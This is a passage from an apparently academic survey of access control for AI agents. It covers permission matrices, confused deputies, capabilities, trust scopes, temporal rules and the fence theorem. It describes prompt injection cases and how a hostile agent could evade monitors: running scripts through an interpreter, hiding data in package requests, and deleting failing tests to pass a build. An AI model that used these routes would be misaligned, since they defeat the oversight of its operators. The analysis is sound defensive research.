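The agent can't make the build pass by deleting the failing tests, because it can't write to them. This restriction works only if the agent also can't write to the settings file that determines which tests run, and a developer could easily forget to protect that file. Append permission lets the agent add to the log without erasing the record of its earlier actions.

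### What changes when the subject is an agent

An ordinary program's behaviour comes mostly from its code, which the matrix can protect as a file. An agent's behaviour also depends on its context, which anyone can add to by writing text the agent reads. The matrix should therefore include the context as an entity, along with any long-term memory that carries notes between sessions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that involved such a memory. The app relied on stored notes as a record of the user's preferences, on the false assumption that only the user could shape them. Text from an outside document or website could also get into the notes and influence later conversations. A column for the memory would not have been enough to prevent this, because the app itself wrote the notes, whether their content came from the user or an outsider. The monitor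 would also have needed to track where the text came from.

**The agent's identity** needs its own row. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes between authority that a user delegates to an agent and authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity. If the agent runs under the user's account, the two share a row. The agent can do whatever the user can, and the logs do not show which of them acted. If the agent has a separate identity, the owner can give it less authority than the user has and revoke its access without locking out the user.

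An agent with its own identity can also have more access than the user. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs, then (user, database) ∉ *R* while (agent, database) ∈ *R*. A monitor that checks only the agent's permissions will therefore allow the request.

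Checking both rows solves this case but does not stop prompt injection. When a manager with database access asks the agent to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send out the salaries, both rows permit reading the database. The instruction comes from the email's author, who has no row.

**Tool servers** usually hold credentials too, and can use the full scope of those credentials. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token. The assistant then has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. A narrower token would fit that task, but the next task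 might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access.

A tool server can apply the right row only if it knows who is calling. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that about 41 per cent offered tools with no authentication. They therefore treat tools, services, devices and organisations as principals, alongside users and agents, and give each its own identity.

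### Effective authority

A list of permissions shows what an agent may do directly. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause the system to perform on any resource at a given moment, including through credentials and tool servers it can reach.

The distinction between permission and authority is older than AI agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates it with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. But if Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and how Alice behaves.

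A cautious estimate of an agent's authority ignores behaviour and assumes that every service will do anything in its power for the agent:

Auth(agent) = *P*(agent) ∪ Auth(*s*₁) ∪ Auth(*s*₂) ∪ ⋯

Here *P*(agent) is the agent's own permissions, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the services that accept its requests. The calculation continues through any services those services can call. Miller and Shapiro point out that such an estimate can reliably rule out access, but otherwise shows only that access may be possible. A designer who knows that a service refuses certain requests can subtract them from the set. The guarantee then depends on the service refusing as expected, so the service becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

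The difference was large in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The agents nominally had access to the package service only to fetch software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the service could make outbound requests on their behalf, so their effective authority included arbitrary requests to the internet, even with their direct connections blocked. In the build matrix above, refusing "other outbound connections" is equally ineffective if the package service will fetch from any address.

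Permission for one step also doesn't imply permission for the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that access to a document need not include permission to send it, though an agent with an open connection can send it unless another rule prevents this.

Nobody yet has a dependable way to calculate effective authority for a real deployment. Parkinson and colleagues propose a component that issues temporary permissions and counts them against a budget, but they concede that it can count only the authority it has issued. It leaves out the authority added by credentials inside tools, tokens that a tool server has kept, and services that someone can trick into misusing their powers.

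### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a story he called nearly true, about a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same folder held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

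Neither program had malfunctioned. The operating system received a request from a program with a licence for that folder, and the compiler wrote where the user had told it to. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from the user for the output and from the operators for the statistics, but no way to specify which authority it was using. The operators first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

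The underlying problem is ambient authority, meaning that a program only has to name a thing and the system checks whether the program may use it, regardless of the purpose. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on Unix. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names, so the program needs the power to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens both files first and passes them on, and the copying program needs nothing else. (It still runs with all the user's authority, because Unix gives it that anyway.)

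An agent with broad credentials is a deputy of this kind, with some added difficulties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that its authority comes from several people and systems at once, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to call the compiler openly.

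Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are commonly used to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none had a fixed check by default on the values in each call, such as the account receiving a payment. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal process carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also refused all 29 unauthorised attempts by a language model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. A hostile agent could still make payments that nobody owes, as long as they go to an account on the list.

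*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) objects more generally that the usual remedies assume the deputy can reason correctly about whose authority it is using. In the paper's example, a service has many customers, and the model fills in the customer's identifier when it calls a tool. Text in an incoming email can influence which identifier the model fills in. The paper proposes taking the authority out of the model's reach. For instance, ordinary software could supply the identifier from the customer's login.

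### Capabilities in untrusted hands

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and also permits its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but would have none for the billing file and so could not direct the compiler to it. The compiler would use a separate capability of its own for the statistics.

Lampson described capabilities as a way to store the matrix by rows, with each domain holding a list of what it may use. Access control lists store it by columns, with each object holding a list of the domains that may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common view that the two are equivalent. With access control lists, a program can name things it has no right to use, which made the compiler's mistake possible. A capability both names a thing and grants the right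 to use it.

This keeps an honest deputy from being confused into misusing its authority, but it doesn't stop a hostile agent from doing so deliberately. If the agent holds capabilities for both the statistics and the output, it can use either for any purpose. The remaining guarantee is that the agent can act only through the capabilities it holds, what others will do for it, and any capabilities they give it.

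Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities do not stop every confused-deputy attack, even when the deputy is honest. The remaining attacks involve implicit designation. Roughly, the attacker passes no capability to the deputy but supplies data that influences which of its own capabilities the deputy uses. Prompt injection works in much the same way. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that would prevent these attacks, but they make the programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking where data came from works with fewer restrictions.

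Critics of capabilities have also objected that anyone who receives one must be trusted not to pass it on. Miller and colleagues reply that a capability can travel only along an existing connection, so a program with no path to Bob can't give him anything. That reply also holds for a hostile agent if the system controls all the agent's connections. But an agent with any channel to Bob can act as his go-between, as Alice did, without handing over the capability.

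Most of the "keys" that agents use are not capabilities in this sense, because anyone who learns the string can use it. If the string is in the agent's context, the agent can send it wherever it can send text. ClawLess's Visible permission, with a proxy behind it, turns such a key into something closer to a capability, because the agent holds a reference that is useless elsewhere. The owner can also withdraw the reference. Miller and colleagues describe the general method for withdrawing access, which is to give out access to a forwarder and later disable the forwarder.

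### Operations without their meaning, and things without a name

The matrix records operations, but a system's owner usually cares about their consequences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this difference a semantic gap. An operating system can restrict which files a browser writes to, but the browser has to enforce the rules about which website receives which cookie. ClawLess checks system calls, and at that level anything the agent does on a remote machine looks like data passing through a socket. Permission to send and receive data may therefore be enough both to download a missing component and to delete one from the package service.

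A rule about a path protects whatever is at that path, but not copies of it elsewhere. For example, a build tool that prints its settings may copy a password from the protected credential file into the build log, which the agent is allowed to read.

Wei and Xiong propose to grant effects in place of permissions. Permission to send email does not specify which email or to whom, whereas an effect does, for example "disclose this summary to Alice". Each tool call *c* comes with a signed contract, κ(*c*), which lists everything the call could do. If *G* is the set of effects that the user has granted for the task, the system must ensure that

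Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*) ⊆ *G*.

Suppose a planted sentence tells the agent to copy the summary to Bob. The contract for that call includes disclosure to Bob, which isn't in *G*, so the monitor refuses. If the user had granted disclosure to either of them, the planted sentence could still get the agent to send the summary to Bob.

The weak point is the first inclusion, which requires the contract to cover everything the call actually does. For outside services, someone has to piece the contract together from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. They have not measured how the scheme performs in use. The scheme would help a good deal with email and payments, where the recipient and the amount capture most of what matters, but less with the build repair, because a genuine fix and a hidden flaw have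 the same listed effect, a change to a source file.

Denying any action that no rule allows gives some protection against forgotten entities, but only if the forbidden action reaches the monitor as a separate request. The package service acted for the agents under its own permissions, and ChatGPT's memory took in outside text as part of its normal operation. ClawLess's formula for *E* ends in an ellipsis, so whoever deploys the agent has to add shared caches, memories and remote accounts. The solver can't detect a missing entity because it checks the rules only for those listed.

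## Trust scopes: deciding what must be trusted and what must not

After listing what the agent can touch, a designer has to decide which parts of the system must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. Lu and colleagues sort the components of a system running ClawLess into four classes:

- **Trusted** components are the software and hardware that enforce the rules. The main one is gVisor, a program that sits between the agent and the host computer and answers most of the agent's system calls itself.
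- **Protected** components make up the rest of the host, including its kernel, the core of the operating system. Lu and colleagues assume that these parts aren't malicious but may have flaws that an attacker could exploit.
- **Untrusted** components are the agent and the software around it in its container.
- **External** components are scripts and other code that the agent downloads or writes.

The host's kernel is an odd member of the protected class, because ClawLess depends on it. ClawLess intercepts system calls with small programs that run inside the kernel, and gVisor runs on top of it as an ordinary process, so an attacker who took over the kernel could switch off every check. By NIST's definition, the kernel therefore belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), where *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system. The "protected" label makes more sense as a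 description of the kernel's exposure, because gVisor leaves the agent few ways to reach the kernel directly.

### Three scopes in a fixed order

The rules refer to three scopes: external code runs in Sandbox, the agent runs in Agent, and gVisor and the other enforcement components run in Monitor. Protected components have no scope because they appear in the rules only as things to guard.

For every entity *e*, the permissions must satisfy

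*P*(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Agent) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Monitor).

The agent chooses which scripts run and can write its own, so it can use a script to do anything the sandbox is allowed to do. In the build example, the agent is allowed to read the test files but not change them. A developer might let the sandbox write to the test folder so that the tests can save their results there. The agent could then write a script that deletes the failing tests. The hierarchy rule forbids this setup because it gives the sandbox a permission that the agent lacks.

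NoExecute keeps the larger permission set in the more trusted scope. If a downloaded script in the sandbox may run a file that the agent may only read, an ordinary "Execute" permission would give the sandbox {Read, Execute} and the agent {Read}, so the less trusted scope would have the larger set. With NoExecute, the sandbox has {Read} and the agent has {Read, NoExecute}.

A single chain of scopes is somewhat rigid. Lu and colleagues suggest adding further scopes, such as a hardware-protected area that manages credentials. That area would need to read keys but not source code, and the agent needs the reverse. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the two scopes would have to sit side by side below the monitor. The monitor must hold every permission that any lower scope holds, which makes a flaw in it especially damaging.

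### The script rule, and whether the rules agree

To send downloaded scripts to the sandbox, ClawLess has the rule

∀*e* ∈ *E*, NoExecute ∈ *P*(*e*, Agent).

The agent may not run anything in its own scope. Anything it launches runs in the sandbox, with at most the agent's permissions on each entity.

Taken literally, NoExecute covers the compiler as well as downloaded scripts, because *e* ranges over everything. The hierarchy extends the ban to the monitor, since NoExecute ∈ *P*(*e*, Agent) and *P*(*e*, Agent) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Monitor). Nothing outside the sandbox may then start a program, so it is unclear what starts the sandbox. The sensible reading is that NoExecute forbids running foreign code with one's own permissions, while launching code in a lower scope is a separate operation. The security model defines no permission for that operation and needs one.

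A hostile agent can also get around the script rule without breaking it. ClawLess enforces NoExecute on files by checking the system call that starts a program. An interpreter already running in the agent's container can read a script as plain text and carry it out without making that call. The language model can likewise follow instructions in a text file. Code run this way has only the agent's permissions, so the outer boundary holds, but the extra sandbox does not restrict it.

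The validator in *Parallax* checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so a compromised agent can write a harmful program and then ask to run it. Sandboxing protects against this better than inspection does, because the sandbox's limits apply whatever the script contains.

The script rule clashes with the credential rule as well as with the rule for /secure:

| Rule | Formula |
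|---|---|
| Scripts | ∀*e* ∈ *E*, NoExecute ∈ *P*(*e*, Agent) |
| Credentials | Credential(*e*) ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = {Visible} |
| The folder /secure | Path(*e*) ∈ {/secure/*} ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = ∅ |

Let *k* be a credential. The credential rule makes *P*(*k*, Agent) equal to {Visible}, but the script rule requires that set to contain NoExecute. The same contradiction arises for a file in /secure, whose permissions must be ∅. A credential stored in /secure adds another, because its permissions would have to be both {Visible} and ∅. All three rules can hold only on a machine that has no credentials and nothing in /secure.

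A more general repair than replacing ∅ with {NoExecute} is to separate the things the agent may do from the one thing it must not do. Write *P*⁺(*e*, Agent) for the agent's permissions with NoExecute left out. The script rule can stay as it is, and the other two become

Credential(*e*) ⇒ *P*⁺(*e*, Agent) ⊆ {Visible}

Path(*e*) ∈ {/secure/*} ⇒ *P*⁺(*e*, Agent) = ∅.

An ordinary credential can now have {Visible, NoExecute}, and everything in /secure has {NoExecute}. Because of the "⊆", the stricter rule applies to a credential in /secure. The agent can't refer to that credential, so a developer who wants the agent to use a key has to store it outside /secure.

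That leaves the sandbox. The hierarchy allows it to have the empty set on a file in /secure, and an empty set permits execution. A downloaded script could then start a program in /secure that it cannot read. One more rule closes this gap:

Path(*e*) ∈ {/secure/*} ⇒ *P*(*e*, Sandbox) = {NoExecute}.

These are probably slips of notation, and Lu and colleagues may well have encoded the rules differently in their software. A solver would find them only if someone used it to check whether all the rules can hold at once on a machine that has a credential. If a developer only checks whether a particular configuration obeys the rules, the solver will reject every realistic one, and the developer may respond by deleting a rule.

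### What other designs trust

Other designs differ in what they trust. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) relies on the kinds of services that large organisations already use to identify users and authorise requests. Parkinson and colleagues rely on the component that issues the agent's credentials. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that, like CaMeL, fix a plan before they read anything untrusted, and it treats the planner as trusted. *Trident* (2026) divides the agent among three language models and trusts none of them.

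The table supposes that the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, is hostile.

| Design | What must work correctly | What still holds | What the planner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, sandbox, monitor and policy | No action that the policy forbids takes effect | Any harm that the policy permits |
| *Parallax* | One engine process, which contains the checks and the tools | Every action goes through the checks | Anything that the checks misjudge |
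| Muruaga | Identity provider, policy services, approval service and audit store | No action outside the agent's scope, and no listed combination of actions within a session | Harmful single actions within its scope |
| Parkinson and colleagues | Credential issuer, stored limits, grant log and the access checks at each resource | No forbidden combination of permissions, and a cap on extra authority over time | Quick, irreversible harm with the authority it holds |
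| Dongol | Planner, interpreter and monitor | The monitor's explicit rules | Leak data through the plan itself |
| *Trident* | Monitor, approval gateway and the administrator's root policy | Every call obeys the root policy | Anything that the root policy allows |

*Parallax* and Muruaga both tested the case of a hostile planner without relying on the model's cooperation. *Parallax* bypassed the model and submitted 280 harmful tool calls directly to the engine. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results somewhat overstate the engine's protection, because the developer had used the tests to find and close gaps in the rules before measuring the final result. The harmful calls were also a fixed list, and an adaptive agent would look for calls the list missed.

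The engine is also a lot to trust. It holds the tools, a web server and full access to the host, and it comes in an 80-megabyte program. Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely.

In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, Muruaga inserted a harmful call just after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the defence, attempts to steal data succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, and with it none did. The defence also reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same kind of action as the user's own task. The gateway checks the kind of action and the resource, so it can't distinguish a false calendar entry from a genuine one. On another benchmark, 60.4 per cent of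 attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded.

A list of trusted components can leave out things that the security guarantee depends on. Parkinson and colleagues class tool servers as potentially hostile, but their design tolerates a hostile tool server only as long as the issuer controls all of that server's credentials, because the issuer can't account for keys that the server keeps for itself.

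The need to trust the company that runs the model is easier to overlook. *Kairos* (2026) trusts only an isolation layer, a monitor and the host. It promises that every effect leaving the isolated area passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These promises hold whatever the agent does and whatever the monitor decides. But a frontier model usually runs on its provider's computers, so *Kairos* treats the connection to the provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Any design that uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with everything the agent reads, even if it doesn't trust the model.

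### Can a design trust the planner?

In a plan-then-execute design, as in CaMeL, planted instructions can't reach the planner, but a planner with a backdoor could still write a hostile plan.

Dongol's definition of security makes the limitation precise. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if

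Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference).

A leak here means that an attacker can tell apart two possible values of the user's secret data. Suppose a hostile planner, asked to repair the build, writes a plan that reads the credential file and sends it to an outside server. The reference agent runs the same plan and leaks the same file, so the real agent counts as secure.

This comes from the scope of the work, not from a mistake in the proofs, which a computer has checked. Dongol puts the planner's correctness out of scope and asks only whether injected text makes things worse. The definition suits that question well because it accepts disclosures that the task requires without anyone having to list them, but it is the wrong definition for a worst-case agent.

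One of Dongol's theorems covers every plan, including hostile ones. If the agent's first read of untrusted text causes the monitor to permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could use, then injected text adds no new leaks in the messages an attacker receives. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover an adaptive model that observes the monitor's responses and uses them to choose when to obey.

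Recent designs differ on whether to trust the planner. *Kaer* (2026), a system for several cooperating agents, lists the planner as trusted and excludes attacks that compromise it, but the planner revises its plan after reading reports from agents that may be malicious. *Kaer* requires each plan to pass a policy check before it runs, which would stop some hostile plans, but it offers no guarantee if the planner is compromised.

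*Trident* takes the opposite position. One of its models plans and never reads untrusted text, another reads untrusted text but has no permissions, and a third writes the rules for each task. A monitor, which is ordinary software, checks everything they produce, and every call must obey a root policy that an administrator wrote in advance. The monitor also counts how many bits of information the planner receives from untrusted data. If the total limit is ten bits, an attacker who controls that data can choose among at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, courses of action.

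The limit on the attacker's influence gives little protection against a hostile planner, which can choose the worst course of action on its own. The root policy still applies, but it has to be broad enough for every task. In the paper's example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three suppliers, while the rules for the task allow only one payment. A call that goes beyond the task's rules normally needs the user's approval, but the monitor approves it automatically if all the call's inputs are trusted. If values that the planner makes up count as trusted, as the design seems to imply, a hostile planner could make further payments without anyone being asked to approve them. A hostile rule-writing model could do much the same by proposing the widest rules that the root policy allows.

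*Trident* is still the safer design if the planner may be hostile, because its root policy holds whatever the planner does and its limits are explicit. Plan-then-execute designs, however, let a person or program inspect the plan before the agent acts. Inspection would probably catch a plan that sends credentials to a strange address, though it might well miss a subtle flaw in the repaired code.

### A language model inside the trusted base

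Fixed rules handle ambiguous actions badly, so several designs use a second language model to judge them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that relying on this model makes the trusted base probabilistic and unpredictable.

A security mechanism can rely on chance, as cryptography does, if an attacker's probability of success is provably tiny. In *Parallax*, for instance, the agent process identifies itself to the engine with a random 128-bit token. An intruder who made a billion guesses would find the token with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, however they chose the guesses. Nobody can give such a bound for a model that judges whether an action is safe, because there is no exact specification of which actions it should allow after which histories, and so there is nothing to prove. An attacker can also improve the odds by choosing the wording carefully.

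A second model, like training, can still add protection as long as it isn't the only barrier. Whether it weakens the guarantee depends on what its verdict can do. Let *D* be the set of actions that the fixed rules allow and *M* the set that the model approves. If an action needs both, the system allows

*D* ∩ *M* ⊆ *D*.

A deceived model may then fail to stop something harmful, but it can't let through anything the rules forbid. It can also block legitimate work, which makes the system less useful but not less secure. If the model can overrule a refusal, the system allows *D* ∪ *M*, and the model is part of the trusted base even if no one lists it there.

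Even as an extra check, a second model adds less than its test scores suggest, because the failure rates of an agent's model and its guard can't simply be multiplied. If each misses one attack in a hundred, more than one in ten thousand may get past both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers developed an attack on each part separately and then defeated both together.

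*Parallax* gives some idea of how much a defence relies on models in practice. Of its 280 test attacks, written policy rules settled 43, a stage that combines pattern-matching rules with a trained classifier settled 163, a separate language model settled 73, and a simulated human decision settled one. *Parallax* describes the first two stages as deterministic. A trained classifier may well give the same answer to the same input every time, but nobody can say in advance how it will answer a new one. The guaranteed part of the result is therefore smaller than the headline figure of 98.9 per cent, and covers only what the written rules and patterns forbid.

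Three attacks succeeded under the default settings, all because the language model misjudged them. It allowed the deletion of a temporary file, a transfer of data to a plausible address, and a command that lists a program's settings. *Parallax* shows the model only the proposed action, without the conversation or the task, to make it hard to manipulate. Without that context, however, the model cannot tell whether an ambiguous action makes sense. More context would improve its judgement but also give a hostile agent more text with which to influence it.

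*AgentKernel* includes two model-based classifiers in its trusted base, one to filter incoming text and one to validate actions. It describes this as an unresolved weakness and leaves open whether fixed checks could replace the action validator. Replacing it may be unnecessary, because a validator that can only refuse actions can't break the guarantee. The text filter matters even less, unless other rules rely on its labels, because a design that assumes a hostile agent loses no guarantee when hostile text gets through.

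## Permissions that depend on what the agent has already done

The rules so far give the agent the same permissions from the start of a task to the end. Lu and colleagues point out that this forces an unattractive choice on the agent's owner. Suppose the agent may read a sensitive file *f* and may write to an outbound socket *s*. Nobody can predict what a language model will do with text it has read, and it could simply recite the file into the socket. In ClawLess's notation, with *C* for the agent's context,

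Read ∈ *P*(*f*, Agent) ⇒ *f* ∈ *C*

Write ∈ *P*(*s*, Agent) ∧ *f* ∈ *C* ⇒ Leaked(*f*).

To show that a system is secure against a hostile agent, we have to assume that the agent will do whatever harm its permissions allow. If it can read a sensitive file and use the network, we must count the file as leaked. With fixed permissions, the owner must therefore hide every sensitive file or cut off the network, even if the agent would never have opened the files, or would have opened them and sent nothing.

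### ClawLess's rule about time

ClawLess avoids this choice by letting permissions change during a run. It borrows two operators from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. □*p*, or "always *p*", means that *p* holds at all future states. ◇*p*, or "eventually *p*", means that it holds at some future state. The rule is

Read ∈ *P*(*f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □¬Write ∈ *P*(*s*, Agent).

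The agent may write to the network connection *s* until it reads the file *f*, after which it may never write to *s* again.

The left side has to mean that the agent uses its read permission at time *t*. If it meant only that the agent holds the permission, the rule would cut off the network at the start, which is the fixed policy again. A clearer version would name the events:

□(read(*f*) → □¬write(*s*)), for every sensitive file *f* and outbound socket *s*.

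A hostile agent could try to get around the rule with sendfile, a Linux system call that copies a file directly to a socket. Before its first read, the agent has both permissions this call needs, so the rule stops the call only if "always" includes the moment of the read itself.

The rule also covers only reads by the agent. If a downloaded script is allowed to read *f* in its sandbox, it can print the contents, and the agent can then read the output and send it without opening *f*. The rule should therefore count reads in either scope. Writes need no such change, because under the scope hierarchy the sandbox loses write permission when the agent does.

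### Three runs of the build repair

ClawLess already keeps credentials out of the context, so suppose instead that the failing test uses a file of real customer records, which the agent must read to find the bug.

| What the agent does | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Reads the records, then sends them to an outside server | Stops the leak |
| Reads the records, copies them into a notes file, and sends the notes in a later session | Misses the leak, if the restriction ends with the session |
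| Reads the records, then asks the package service for a missing component | Blocks legitimate work |

The result of the second run depends on how long "always" lasts. Taken literally, it means that an agent that has once opened the records can never use the network again, for any task. Lu and colleagues don't say when the restriction ends. An owner would probably lift it at the start of a new session, when the context is empty. But the notes file would still be there, and because it isn't on the list of sensitive files, reading it wouldn't trigger the restriction again. Forbidding the agent to write any lasting file after it has read the records would close this gap, but then the agent couldn't save its repair.

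Although the download request in the third run contains only a component's name, a hostile agent could choose that name to convey information. If it can pick among 1,024 components, each request can carry ten bits of the customer records to anyone who sees the requests. The developer can often avoid the problem by having the agent fetch all the components before it opens the records.

The rule can also cut the agent off from its own model. In ClawLess, the harness runs in the container with the agent. If the model runs on its provider's computers, the harness sends the context out through a socket at every step, so the agent would stop working once it read a sensitive file. To prevent this, the owner has to exempt that connection, and the provider then receives the records.

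### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost the same rule, no sending after a file read, to illustrate what he called a security automaton. This is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each step the program takes. If the table has no entry for a step, the monitor stops the program. (Schneider adds that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference.)

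| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No entry | Stay |

A monitor of this kind sees the steps of one run, up to the present. Schneider worked out what that implies. Let Π be the set of all runs that the program could produce. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must have the form

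for every run σ in Π, *p*(σ) holds,

where *p* is a test on a single run. The test must also meet two conditions. If a partial run fails it, no continuation can make up for the failure, and any run that fails must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies of this form are called safety properties, and they say that some bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control is one, because the bad thing is a forbidden operation.

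A rule that uses "eventually" is usually not a safety property. Suppose the agent must eventually delete its copy of the customer records. However long it has delayed, it could still comply, so no finite run breaks the rule. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor that can only refuse steps still can't enforce it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The monitor can observe the tenth minute passing but can't prevent it. ClawLess defines "eventually", but the rules that Lu and colleagues present use only "always".

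Secrecy is not a safety property either, because whether an agent leaks data depends on what it would have done with different data, which isn't part of the run. Suppose two agents each read the customer records and then send the digit 7. The first would have sent 7 whatever the records contained, while the second sends the last digit of the first customer's balance, which happens to be 7. Their runs are identical, but only the second agent leaks anything.

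A monitor that sees only the agent's actions therefore has to treat both agents alike. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules out the flow. ClawLess's rule is one such policy. It forbids all sending after the read because the monitor can't determine which messages depend on the secret, so it blocks the package request too. A more precise rule could block fewer harmless messages, but no rule that considers one run at a time can get every case right.

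### The fence theorem

A designer can still prove a claim about secrecy in advance and rely on a simple monitor to enforce the proof's assumptions. Dongol does this for agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. The monitor's rule, a fence, withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text, which an attacker may have written. ClawLess's rule also needs only two states, but it takes effect when the agent reads a secret. An agent that is hostile from the start could send out secrets before the fence takes effect.

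The proof again uses the reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the user's secrets, Act(*r*) the texts that the attacker supplied, and Obs(*r*) what the attacker saw. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

Sec(*r*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*r*₂) = σ₂, Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets if the attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results, because the attacker can then tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent starting from the same memory and trusted inputs also leak that pair.

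The attacker's text must be the same in both reference runs, but it may differ from the text that the real agent read. For example, suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains an instruction that makes the assistant send the calendar. This counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

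The definition of relative security is sometimes too weak. Suppose the plan lets anyone guess a secret number and tells them whether the guess is right. An injected agent that sends the number outright still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers there is a guess that tells them apart. Dongol therefore also gives a stricter, "uniform" definition, in which the reference agent's input may not depend on the secret. The fence meets both definitions.

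**The fence theorem** applies when the fence withdraws, at the first untrusted read, every tool that an injected instruction can call, and nothing gives those tools back. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan, whichever texts the model mistakes for instructions. This holds because the real agent differs from the reference agent only in the extra calls it makes on an attacker's instructions. It can't make such a call before it reads untrusted text, and after that the monitor refuses the call without any visible effect. The attacker therefore sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown.

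Dongol uses three small agents to show that the position of the fence matters. Each agent reads a secret and an email from the attacker, and raises the fence itself by calling Lock, which removes its access to the tool for sending messages.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, Lock | The secret, between the second and third steps |
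| Middle fence | Email, Lock, secret | Whatever was already in memory, for instance from an earlier session |
| Early fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

The middle fence is the tempting mistake, because it does protect the secret that the developer had in mind.

A fence can block useful work. An agent that repairs a build reads documentation from the web, and after that it would lose every tool that a planted instruction could misuse. Dongol also modelled a reported attack in which an issue posted on a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A fence on pull requests stops the attack, but it would also stop the agent from proposing a fix for the issue. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools, so the definition doesn't measure this loss, and even a monitor that refuses everything counts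 as relatively secure.

The owner of a long-running agent will want to restore its tools at some point. Restoring them while the old email is still in the context brings the leak back. Restoring them at the start of a new session is safe, assuming the model doesn't keep obeying injected instructions forever, but only if the attacker's text is no longer in the context. In Dongol's model of the ChatGPT memory flaw, each new session emptied the context and then loaded the stored notes, including the attacker's instruction, while the tools were available again. Treating the loading of memory as an untrusted read fixes this. The notes file in the second run of the build repair needs a similar precaution, since it also carries something dangerous past the end of a session.

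### What the theorem assumes and excludes

The theorem applies to a real system only under seven conditions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter a step.
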